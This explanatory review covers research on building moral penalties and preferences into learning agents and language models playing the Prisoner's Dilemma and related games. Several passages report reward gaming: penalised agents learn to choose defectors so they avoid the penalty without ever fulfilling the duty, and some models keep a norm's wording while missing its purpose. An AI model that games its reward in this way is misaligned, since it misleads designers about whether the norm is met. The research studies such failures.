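Intentions also matter when an agent judges its partner. The economist Matthew Rabin put them into a model of fairness in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). In this model, how kind a player is depends on what it gives the partner, compared with what it could have given:

kindness = (payoff given − fair payoff) / (most it could give − least it could give)

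The player calculates these amounts from what it expects the partner to do. The fair payoff is halfway between the most and the least the player could give the partner, leaving out any outcome that another outcome would improve on for both players. The formula gives these values for the payoffs in Tennant and colleagues' three games.

| Game | Partner expected to cooperate: cooperate / defect | Partner expected to defect: cooperate / defect |
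|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | +½ / −½ | +½ / −½ |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | +½ / −½ | 0 / −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 / −1 | +½ / −½ |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is always kind and defecting always unkind, so a record of moves is enough to judge kindness. In the other two games, the moves alone are not enough. Someone who cooperates in the Volunteer's Dilemma while expecting the partner to defect is only avoiding the worst outcome for both, which the model does not count as kind. Someone who cooperates while expecting the partner to cooperate is giving up a point for the partner's sake.

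A player's total utility is its own payoff plus the partner's kindness multiplied by (1 + its own kindness). The player therefore gains by being kind to a kind partner and unkind to an unkind one. To judge the partner's kindness, it has to estimate what the partner expected it to do, so its utility depends on its belief about the partner's belief. A penalty based on states and actions cannot depend on such beliefs unless the designer adds them to the state.

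The model does not guarantee cooperation, even between kind players. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a kind partner gets 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 for cooperating and 4 + ½ × ½ = 4.25 for defecting. Cooperation becomes the better reply only if the payoffs are less than half as large. Kindness, like a penalty of fixed size, no longer changes the player's choice once the payoffs are large enough.

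Rabin also considered a partner that can only cooperate. The most and the least it can give are then the same, and he set its kindness to zero. The other player therefore has no kindness to return, and defects. The penalty for defecting against a cooperator would still apply, because it depends on what the partner did, not on whether it had a choice.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people take such alternatives into account. One person proposed how to divide 10 points, and another could accept the division or reject it, which left both with nothing. In every version of the game, the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2, but the alternative offer varied.

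| Proposer's alternative (own share, other's share) | Responders who rejected the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10, 0 | 9% |

Responders rejected the same offer almost five times as often when the proposer could have split the points equally as when the only alternative was to offer nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain this difference. Accepting gives the responder 2 − 6α and rejecting gives 0, so a responder should reject whenever α is above one third, whatever else the proposer could have done. The formula does help explain the 18% who rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice, since they can only have objected to the outcome.

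A designer could allow for the alternatives by recording them in the state, since they are usually part of the rules of the game. Beliefs and intentions are harder to include because the agent cannot observe them directly.

### Accidents and betrayals

Suppose a partner means to cooperate but sometimes defects by mistake. The agent's state contains only the move, so accidental and deliberate defections lead to the same state, the same Q-values, and the same choice of reply. The norm permits retaliation in both cases. Changing the size of the penalty cannot help, because the agent still has no information about the partner's intention.

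A longer record gives statistical evidence. Suppose one partner in ten always defects and the rest defect by accident in 5% of rounds. After one defection, the chance that the partner is a habitual defector is 69%, and after two in a row it is 98%. An agent that kept such a record could forgive a first defection and retaliate after the second, but it would still be guessing whether any particular defection was deliberate. It would also forgive anyone who deliberately betrayed it only once.

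A designer could exempt an agent's own accidental defections from the penalty, since the agent's program can record whether each move was random exploration or a choice based on its estimates. This would match the common view that an accident deserves less blame. However, the agent discovers what the norm forbids by exploring. If the reward also included game payoffs, the agent would learn from the exempted defections only that defecting increases its payoff.

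### Is the penalty Kantian?

Tennant and colleagues cite Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with duty-based ethics, for the label "Deontological". The norm they encoded comes from society, whereas Kant held that moral law comes from a person's own reason and that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

In one of his examples, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them and the plan would fail. The man therefore cannot consistently will that everyone act on his principle.

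The penalty contains no such test. The designer chooses the norm, and the agent learns only what loses it points. The norm might still pass the test, but the test does not clearly single it out. If everyone cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, two players who started with the same move would repeat it indefinitely, even if that move was defection. If everyone cooperated unconditionally, all players would cooperate from the start. Unconditional cooperation is closer to the reward of the kindness agent, which Tennant and colleagues class as virtue ethics.

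Kant also distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in line with it. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business does the right thing, but not because it is right. An agent that cooperates to avoid losing 5 points is more like this shopkeeper when the designer adds the penalty to game payoffs, since the agent then keeps the norm only as long as doing so gives it a higher total. The comparison is weaker when the agent receives only the penalty, because it has no separate aim, such as profit, that keeping the norm serves.

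### A reward based on universalising

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull brought a version of Kant's question into a player's preferences in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Let π(x, y) be a player's payoff when it uses strategy x and its partner uses y. Its utility is:

U = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

The first part is the payoff the player actually gets. The second is what it would get if its partner used the same strategy. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to morality. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used these preferences to tune a language model in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, and describe them as balancing self-interest with Kantian concerns about the right thing to do.

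With Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, the utilities are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Defect** | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

Cooperating is better when κ is above 1/3, whatever the partner does. A selfish player facing tit for tat also does better by cooperating when its discount factor is above 1/3, because its partner will copy a defection in later rounds. A *homo moralis* player instead gives weight κ to the payoff of 1 that it would get if its partner made the same choice now, so it needs neither a memory nor a partner that responds.

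The threshold does not depend on the units, because multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies both parts of the formula by ten. But it changes with the temptation to defect. If exploiting a cooperator earned 6 points instead of 4, a player with κ = 0.4 would defect, because it would get 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

Above the threshold, *homo moralis* cooperates even with a partner that always defects, whereas the conditional norm leaves the agent free to retaliate. The player ignores its actual payoff only at κ = 1, a case that Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*. Even then, it chooses the strategy that would give the highest payoff if everyone used it, while Kant asked whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle.

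## Mixed populations: exploitation and avoidance

In the two-player experiments, the penalised agent could not choose its partner. In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues let sixteen agents choose their partners. The penalty for defecting against a cooperator stayed the same, but agents could now follow the norm either by cooperating with cooperators or by avoiding them.

### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

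Five of the nine agent types had appeared in the two-player study: selfish, penalised, kindness, utilitarian and equality. The other four had the opposite aims. An anti-utilitarian agent tried to lower the total payoff, and an inequality agent tried to make the payoffs unequal. An aggressive agent received 5 points whenever it defected, and a malicious agent received 5 points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

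In each episode, every agent chose a partner, which could not refuse, and the pair played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Leibo and colleagues' payoffs. Before choosing, an agent saw the last move of each of the other fifteen. It then played based only on its partner's last move. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and both learned from the rewards in games where that agent had chosen the partner. Throughout the 30,000 episodes, agents chose 5% of their moves and 10% of their partners at random. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

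A partner's last move was usually against a third agent. The penalty therefore applied to defecting against any agent that had just cooperated, no matter with whom, which makes it a norm about reputation.

By the end, about 70% of agents cooperated in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, and about 60% in the population with a penalised majority. Yet the penalised agents themselves learned to cooperate almost all the time, and did so sooner than any other type.

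All three populations contained ten agents whose rewards favour cooperation: the eight in the majority and one of each of the other two types. If those ten cooperated except for random moves and every agent played equally often, the cooperation rate would be at least 62%. The population with the penalised majority cooperated slightly less than that because the majority kept choosing anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which brought defectors into more games. When two penalised agents play each other, both cooperate, but when one of them picks an aggressive partner, only the penalised agent does.

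### Why penalised agents choose defectors

A trained penalised agent defects against a cooperator only when it moves at random. It moves at random in 5% of rounds, and half of those moves are defections, so it defects in 2.5% of rounds. With ξ = 5, its average penalty against a cooperator is therefore 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per round.

If the partner's last move was a defection, neither of the agent's moves can trigger the penalty, so the average is 0. The network that chooses partners learns from these rewards to assign a cooperator a value 0.125 lower than a defector's, so it picks the defector.

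The gap is tiny, but nothing offsets it, because the agent's reward does not include game payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator would earn 3 points from the game and cooperating with a defector earns 0, so the agent gives up 3 points to avoid an expected loss of 0.125. A smaller penalty shrinks the gap, to 0.025 at ξ = 1, but choosing the defector still gives the higher expected reward. Tennant and colleagues tried smaller values of ξ and found that they made no difference to the overall results.

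The gap is much wider early in training. An agent that still defects against cooperators half the time loses 2.5 points per round with them, so it can learn to avoid them before it learns to cooperate with them. This would fit with how cooperation in the penalised-majority population fell to its final level within about a thousand episodes.

An agent that never slipped would get 0 from either kind of partner and would have no reason to prefer defectors. In that respect, the avoidance is a response to the agent's own unreliability, and keeping away from people one might harm has some merit. But the agent gets the same reward for treating a cooperator well as for never meeting one, so it can avoid the penalty without ever fulfilling the duty. The networks that learned to stand still in the simulated café had found a similar way to avoid penalties.

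Other rewards do not produce this preference. A utilitarian agent that cooperates gets 6 points with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so it should look for cooperators. A kindness agent gets 5 points for cooperating with anyone, so its reward gives it no reason to prefer either. The kindness reward is equivalent to a penalty for every defection, so a penalty alone does not cause avoidance. Avoidance arises when the penalty depends on the partner, because the agent can then escape it by choosing a different one.

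### Who gains from the avoidance

When the penalised agent chose a defector as its partner, it could have defected without penalty, but it kept cooperating. The two moves are worth the same to it in this situation, as they were in the two-player games, but a neural network rarely gives two moves exactly equal estimates. Penalties for defecting against cooperators may have lowered the network's estimate for defecting in general. The agent earned 0 from each such game and its partner earned 4, whereas each would have earned 1 if the agent had defected.

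Penalised agents earned the lowest game reward of all nine types, but their intrinsic reward was high in many populations, especially when their own type was in the majority. In the population with a penalised majority, the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents earned especially high game rewards. This was of little use to the anti-utilitarian agent, which is intrinsically rewarded for a low total payoff. Exploiting a cooperator produces a total of 4, while mutual defection produces 2, so the anti-utilitarian agent avoided the penalised agents and chose the aggressive one. The penalised agents still kept choosing the anti-utilitarian agent as a partner.

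In these populations an agent's type never changes, however badly it does, whereas in evolutionary models agents can copy others that earn more. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han model guilt as a loss of payoff that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. Unlike an intrinsic penalty, this loss counts when others compare payoffs to decide whom to copy. An earlier version, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), gives the results in detail. When every agent plays every other, agents that feel guilty whatever their partner does never spread, because guiltless defectors exploit them. Agents that feel guilty only if their partner does too can spread, provided they lose little payoff by finding out what the partner feels. They do best when guilt lowers their payoff by about as much as cooperating does. If guilt lowers it by much less, agents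 that feel guilty but keep defecting do better.

Unconditional guilt survives only on networks where agents play their neighbours, because guilt-prone agents form clusters that shelter them from defectors. Tennant and colleagues' penalised agents could have formed such a cluster, since they made up half the population and could choose one another, but their reward led them to choose other partners.

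### Partner choice among selfish agents

Partner choice has the opposite effect when every agent is selfish. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) used the same payoffs and almost the same procedure. With random partners, agents learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose partners, they defected at first, then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated and exploit them. A cooperative record became valuable because agents with one played more games. From about episode 5,000, agents began to retaliate against partners known to defect. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the chosen partners had just cooperated, and after 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation, with tit for tat the most common strategy.

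This works because a selfish agent earns 3 more points with a cooperative partner than with a defecting one, whichever move it makes itself. Selfish agents therefore look for cooperators, and an agent that defects drives future partners away. In a population with a penalised majority, defecting attracts partners instead, so a selfish agent gains 1 point by defecting now and may gain 4 more each time a penalised agent picks it as a result.

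Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed the selfish case mathematically. They imposed fixed rules for changing partners on learners whose whole strategy is a probability of cooperating. Always staying and always switching both lead to universal defection. A rule of staying only after mutual cooperation can raise cooperation, but only if the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate, since otherwise a new partner is no better or worse than the old one. When each learner plays two rounds before updating, the condition is

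b × V > 2c

where b is what a player gains from its partner's cooperation, c is what it gains by defecting, and V is the variance of cooperation rates across the population. Here b is 3 and c is 1, so V would have to exceed 2/3. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/4, so two rounds are not enough with these payoffs. More rounds relax the condition, because a partnership between cooperators then has longer to pay off.

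Selfish agents can also learn such a rule. In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini report that agents with no prior information about their partners learned to defect in the first interactions and later to reciprocate, leaving defectors and staying with cooperators.

Exploitation and avoidance both depend on what agents know about one another. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues found that when thirty selfish agents knew each partner only from their own experience, exploitation became the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen bystander also saw each game, over 90% of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation.

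More information about partners can also reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 selfish agents chose their partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, mutual cooperation spread quickly. When they also saw who the partner was, it fell below 30% of games. A defector then had to learn only how to exploit its chosen victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. Showing five or ten past moves brought mutual cooperation back above 50%. Without identities, however, longer records slowed the spread of cooperation, because defectors could tell agents that always cooperate from agents that retaliate. Defectors could use such records to pick out a penalised agent that cooperates with everyone.

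Recent simulations with language models also mix moral types, but the models get their values from a description instead of learning them from a penalty. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents received the fewest messages and the smallest share of what others gave away, although no rule required the other agents to withhold help. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared societies of altruistic, selfish and mixed agents that harvest a shared resource. Among the simple rule-based agents used as a baseline, altruists kept the resource going longer than selfish agents when it grew slowly, and mixed societies usually did best when it was plentiful. Among language models given more time to adapt, however, smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, while some altruistic societies harvested too little and starved.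 Neither study tests the norm penalty, but the second suggests that a mixture that works for one kind of agent may not work for another.

### How equality agents influenced a selfish one

In most of Tennant and colleagues' populations, the selfish agent learned to defect nearly all the time. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation fell to about 10% of its moves during the second half of training. Only with a majority of equality agents did it keep cooperating, on close to 40% of its moves.

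The equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time, and the researchers think this led the selfish agent to cooperate at a similar rate. The rate alone cannot explain this, because defecting against partners that cooperate at random 40% of the time still earns one point more than cooperating. The selfish agent can only have gained from cooperating if its past actions affected how others treated it.

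Equality agents have a reason to respond to a partner's record, because they do best by matching the move they expect. This can give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Its next partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it, so it gains overall if cooperating now raises the chance of that cooperation by more than about a third. Utilitarian, kindness and penalised agents cooperate with defectors too, so they give a selfish agent no such reason.

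However, this population cooperated little overall, because its equality came as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. A majority that always cooperates produces more cooperation in total, but leaves the selfish agent free to exploit it.

### Possible repairs

A designer could change the reward so that avoiding cooperators no longer scores best. The table gives the average reward per round for an agent that cooperates or defects, whichever is better for it, but makes the other move by accident in 2.5% of rounds.

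| Reward | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is a defector | Tested with partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 alone | −0.125 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 for cooperating with anyone (kindness) | 4.875 | 4.875 | Yes |
| Penalty, plus 1 for cooperating with a cooperator | 0.85 | 0 | Apparently not |
| Penalty, minus 1 for choosing a defector | −0.125 | −1 | Apparently not |
| Penalty plus game payoffs | 2.9 | 0.975 | Apparently not |

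The kindness reward removes the reason to seek out defectors, and cooperation in its population reached 70%. The population settled only around episode 13,000, after a period of increasing defection by the kindness agents. The reward also changes the norm, which no longer permits retaliation.

A reward for cooperating with cooperators would keep that permission. It has to exceed ξq/(1 − q), where q is how often the agent defects by accident. This threshold is 0.13 for a trained agent but 5 for a beginner that defects half the time, so a small reward might not exceed it until the agent has already formed a habit of avoidance. The malicious agent provides indirect evidence that such a reward would guide the choice of partner. It earned its 5 points only from partners that had just cooperated, and it learned to avoid selfish agents and look for penalised and kind ones. However, the reward would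 also encourage the agent to seek as many rewarded encounters as possible, which the norm doesn't require.

A penalty for choosing defectors needs to exceed only 0.125 once the agent is trained, but it would also apply to choosing a partner whose last move was a defection in retaliation against an exploiter. In Anastassacos and colleagues' selfish population, tit-for-tat agents already lost partners after punishing a defector. Judging partners by their standing would spare retaliators, but the penalty would still discourage agents from giving a former defector the chance to cooperate.

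Other agents could also make defecting less profitable by punishing it, but no agent punished the exploiters in Tennant and colleagues' populations. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) combined punishment with partner choice and reputation, and found the most cooperation when an agent's reputation reflected both how it played and how it punished. Punishment would address the exploitation, but an agent with an intrinsic penalty would still lose less by choosing a defector as its partner.

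Adding the game payoffs to the penalty looks like the most promising repair. The agent would then earn about 1.9 points more per round with a cooperator than with a defector, and it would have an incentive to defend itself when a defector chose it. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues left combinations of moral and selfish rewards to future work. They have since trained language models with both game payoffs and the penalty, but in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma without a choice of partner. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on that design.

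The calculation also gives an upper limit for the penalty. This agent earns 3.025 − 0.025ξ points per round with a cooperator and 0.975 with a defector, so above ξ = 82 it would again do better to choose defectors. A designer might well exceed that limit, since a penalty larger than any total reward in the game would have to be above 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 at this study's discount factor. A penalty that large would stop deliberate exploitation, but the agent would go back to avoiding cooperators.

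## Training language models with a moral penalty

The agents in the partner-choice experiments began with untrained networks, so they learned about cooperation only from their rewards. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, before anyone trains it to play. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant et al., 2025) tested whether the penalty for defecting against a cooperator could change how such a model plays.

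### The disguised game

The researchers used Gemma2-2b-it, a 2024 model with about two billion parameters. They chose a very small model because many agents that run on people's own devices are likely to use one.

In each round, the model reads a payoff table, both players' last moves, the points those moves earned, and a question about which action it would take to get the highest possible score. The prompt never mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2", so that the model cannot simply recall what it has read about the game. The model must answer with one of these two labels and give no reasons. The question is the same whatever reward the model is trained on, so the penalty has to counteract the instruction to maximize the score.

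Any answer other than a legal move earns −6, which is less than any legal move earns under any of the study's rewards. Without the −6, a model could avoid the norm penalty (ξ = 3) by answering with something irrelevant, much as the networks in the simulated café avoided theirs by standing still.

The researchers used proximal policy optimisation instead of Q-learning. It directly raises the probability of answers that earn more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earn less. An extra term kept the model close to its original version so that it did not lose its language ability. Each episode started from a random pair of last moves. The model then played five rounds against tit for tat, or three against a second model that was also learning, and was updated once. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds.

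### What the four rewards produced

| Reward | Points per round | Result against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | Own payoff | Defects |
| Penalty alone | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and comes to cooperate in general |
| Total payoff | Both players' payoffs added together | Reaches mutual cooperation |
| Payoff plus penalty | Own payoff, minus 3 for each violation | Keeps the norm, but defects about as often as it cooperates |

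The selfish agent defects against tit for tat, although a patient agent would earn more by cooperating. This is probably because the training method credits each answer only with the reward from its own round, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Defecting is then worth one point more in every state, so ξ has to exceed 1 to make cooperation the better choice, even against tit for tat.

The same assumption explains the result for the model trained on payoff plus penalty. After its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting. After its partner defects, defecting is worth 1 point more. The model therefore does best by copying its partner's last move, which makes it a second tit-for-tat player. Two such players cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, depending on how they start. Averaged over random starts, each cooperates in exactly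 half of all rounds, which matches the experiment. Adding the payoff therefore leaves many pairs stuck in mutual defection or alternating exploitation, neither of which the norm forbids.

The penalty alone favors neither reply to a defector, yet the model drifted towards cooperating with everyone during training. The texts for different states differ by only a few words, so a penalty for answering "action2" in one state probably makes that answer less likely in the others too. A Q-table would not have this side effect because it has a separate entry for each state.

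When two models learned together, the selfish and penalised models behaved much as they had against tit for tat. The other two rewards led to slightly more defection.

### Retraining a selfish model

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on game payoffs for 500 episodes, then on the penalty or the total payoff for another 500. The models gave up part of their selfish strategy but cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout.

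These models had only half as long to learn from the moral reward. A model that always defects also rarely triggers the penalty. Against tit for tat, its defections count as violations only in the first two rounds, and only when the random starting moves include cooperation. On average, the penalty applies in one round out of five. The total-payoff reward does not depend on the starting moves in this way, since cooperating adds 2 points to the total in every round.

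### A norm or a habit?

A model can avoid penalties without learning a norm. To find out what carried over from training, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games, against a partner that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" (cooperate) and "action4" (defect).

In all of the games, the penalised models almost never defected after their partner had cooperated. They mostly defected after their partner had defected, despite drifting towards general cooperation in training. Nothing in the reward would have preserved their earlier preference. This difference in their responses is the best evidence that the models had learned more than a preference for one word, since their answers depended on what the partner had done.

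But the games also show that the models had not learned the norm's purpose. In one game, Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 points if both "defect", 1 if both "cooperate" and nothing if they differ. Refusing to "defect" there protects nobody from exploitation, so a model that refuses is following the norm's wording without serving its purpose. The designer's formula still counts this as perfect compliance.

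The model trained on total payoff failed more visibly. It cooperated almost always in every game, including Defective Coordination, where mutual defection gives the highest total. The next table shows the total payoffs and the average share of the maximum that a player who always cooperates would achieve with a random partner.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Share of maximum from always cooperating |
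|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13% |

In the experiment, the model likewise came closest to the maximum in Chicken and did worse in the three coordination games at the bottom of the table, especially the last. A fixed habit of cooperating is enough to produce this pattern. Because of this habit, the model also violated the norm almost as rarely as the penalised models did, so a low rate of violations does not by itself show that a model has learned the norm.

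When the researchers went back to the original words but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse. Each model had learned to favour a particular word and kept choosing it after its meaning changed. The new words had avoided this problem, but the lower number still meant "cooperate". When the researchers instead reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, selfish models again appeared more cooperative than moral ones, apparently because the models were choosing by position. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

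The models performed well when payoffs were written out in sentences. They did less well with a story without numbers about two flatmates deciding whether to clean. Their choices were closer to random, though models trained on moral rewards still tended to cooperate.

The training also affected prompts that had nothing to do with the dilemma. When prompted only to choose "action3" or "action4" in a game, most models picked one of the two words more than 80% of the time, and the penalised model strongly favoured "action3". The prompt gave no payoffs, so neither word meant cooperation. Tennant and colleagues consider two explanations. The moral values may have spread to anything called a game, or the model may have learned to pick the lower number. When the prompt also mentioned that the other player had last chosen "action3", the selfish model tended to answer "action4", as if exploiting a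 cooperator.

The untrained model rarely gave a legal answer, so it is hard to measure how much training changed the models. Adding a description of the moral value to the untrained model's instructions did not help, so the study cannot compare the penalty with telling a model the norm.

### Teaching by example

Lu and colleagues trained a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on worked examples instead of rewards. They computed the best choices for a *homo moralis* player, which gives weight κ to what it would earn if its partner used the same strategy. They then trained one version of the model to imitate those choices and a second to imitate a purely self-interested player.

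The training examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each version had 400 examples with different payoffs, and each example included the calculation and the answer. For *homo moralis*, κ was 0.5. The researchers selected most of the examples so that other kinds of player, such as a pure altruist, would have chosen differently. The table gives average cooperation rates over six sets of payoffs and compares them with results from 112 people.

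| Player | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Tuned to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral version looks much like the untuned model on average, but it responded to the payoffs in a way the untuned model did not. In one set of payoffs, exploiting a cooperator earned 90 points, being exploited earned 10 and mutual cooperation earned 45. If everyone exploited cooperative first movers, a player equally likely to have either role would average 50 points, more than from mutual cooperation. *Homo moralis* therefore has no moral objection to exploitation here, and the moral version cooperated with a cooperator only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for the other five sets of payoffs.

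The tuned model did not follow the formula exactly. When mutual cooperation earned 55 points instead of 45, and mutual defection 20 instead of 15, it always cooperated with a cooperator. But given what it expected of its partner, the formula still favours exploitation, because the 35 extra points outweigh the moral loss. Lu and colleagues fitted a model of preferences to its choices and estimated κ at 0.41, up from 0.05 before tuning. They also estimated a guilt weight of 0.44, although the examples assumed none. That weight was 0.61 before tuning, so the tuning seems to have added a new preference without fully removing an old one.

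The self-interested version has a clearer fault. It always cooperated when moving first, even when defecting would have earned more given its predictions about its partner. Lu and colleagues suspect the selection of examples caused this, since cooperating first was the best choice in many of them.

Describing either kind of player in the model's instructions, without tuning, still produced high cooperation that did not vary with the payoffs as it should. Tuning also affected choices in situations very different from the training game. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, the moral version preferred cars that save the most people just as strongly when family members were on board, while the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car for its family. This is broader evidence of transfer than results from similar payoff tables.

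A model trained by imitation doesn't have to break a norm to learn it. But the designer has to work out the right choice for every example, while a penalty only requires defining what triggers it.

### Training the reasoning as well

An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that Tennant and colleagues did not prove that a moral principle had generalised, because their test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. They also argue that the training ignored how a model reaches its decisions. An and Du's method rewards a model for both its choice and its reasoning in written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again.

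An and Du started from 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an option under each framework. In the dilemma about the wounded enemy, it chose to kill as a utilitarian and to refuse as the other two. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

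A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained for each framework. The training method samples four answers to a dilemma and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer earns 3 points for choosing the option that fits the framework, −1 for the other option and −3 if the choice is unclear. It also earns 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. The right choice with none of these words scores 3 and the wrong choice with the full word bonus scores 1, so the model cannot make up for a wrong choice by using moral vocabulary.

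| Framework | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | No improvement |

These gains are smaller than they look. Each framework's score is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the share of the model's choices that match the framework, and a small τ magnifies the differences between frameworks. After utilitarian training, the utilitarian score was 0.964 and the deontological score was 0.014, a ratio of 69. Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so τ is at most 1/ln 69, or about 0.24. After deontological training, the scores were 0.657 for deontology and 0.265 for utilitarianism. With τ that small, the model's choices matched the deontological answers at most about 21 percentage points more often than the utilitarian ones.

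An and Du also report the best score at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves, which favours scores that were high by chance. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through its 150 training steps and then fell. The answers it learned to match also reflect Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of deontology. Even so, a dilemma about a new subject is a harder test than a new payoff table, and the utilitarian result in particular is too large to dismiss.

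Tennant and colleagues write the norm into the reward as an explicit rule, so anyone can read it and check whether the model broke it. In *MoralReason*, the rule exists only in another model's judgements, so the method can cover situations for which nobody has written a trigger, but a designer cannot inspect the rule directly.

### Larger models that already cooperate

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* applies the penalty design to larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. The models played tit for tat for up to 200 episodes and received their payoffs plus a moral reward weighted by one half.

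The largest model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training. In one training run, the moral reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. A model that hardly ever defects can learn very little from a penalty for defection, and the training curves were flat.

The model's accuracy on 200 questions about right and wrong nevertheless fell from 78% to 66.5%, while a copy trained only on payoffs scored 77.5%. The drop was not general, since the two smaller models, with eight and nine billion parameters, improved slightly on the same questions. The large model also became much better at sticking to ethical choices when instructed to play an amoral character. Training with random rewards had no such effect. But random rewards came after every answer and moral rewards almost never came, so the comparison cannot show that the moral content of the rewards caused the improvement.

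Other models cooperate at very different rates before any tuning. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models in repeated games. When partners changed between rounds, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people. But when Lu and colleagues gave their games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models built for reasoning, the models almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so there would be many defections to penalize.

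A moral penalty might also matter for cooperative models that later train on their own payoffs. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that such training made several open models play greedily in three repeated games: a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two about dividing items, one of which had players exchange messages first. The greedy models could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily.

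Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the learning rule and adds no moral reward. The learner tracks whether its recent rounds went better or worse than expected. The update makes actions that benefit the partner more likely if those rounds went better, and less likely if they went worse. The resulting models cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. The method needs access to the partner's rewards during training, but the finished model does not. Cooperation also depends on how well it serves the agent, so the method does not protect a partner that the agent could safely exploit.

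Research on longer games has pursued other goals. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles and debate in public. Training, which did not involve a moral penalty, made the models better at inferring those roles and predicting what others would do, and the effects depended on the reward.

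Nobody appears to have published a test of the penalty on a current frontier model. The largest model trained with it dates from 2024, and the experiment that best isolates the penalty's effect used a model less than a tenth that size, which had to answer in one word without reasoning. A useful test would have to start with a current model that defects, because otherwise the penalty would almost never apply. It would also have to change the wording and layout afterwards, since those changes exposed the small model's habits.
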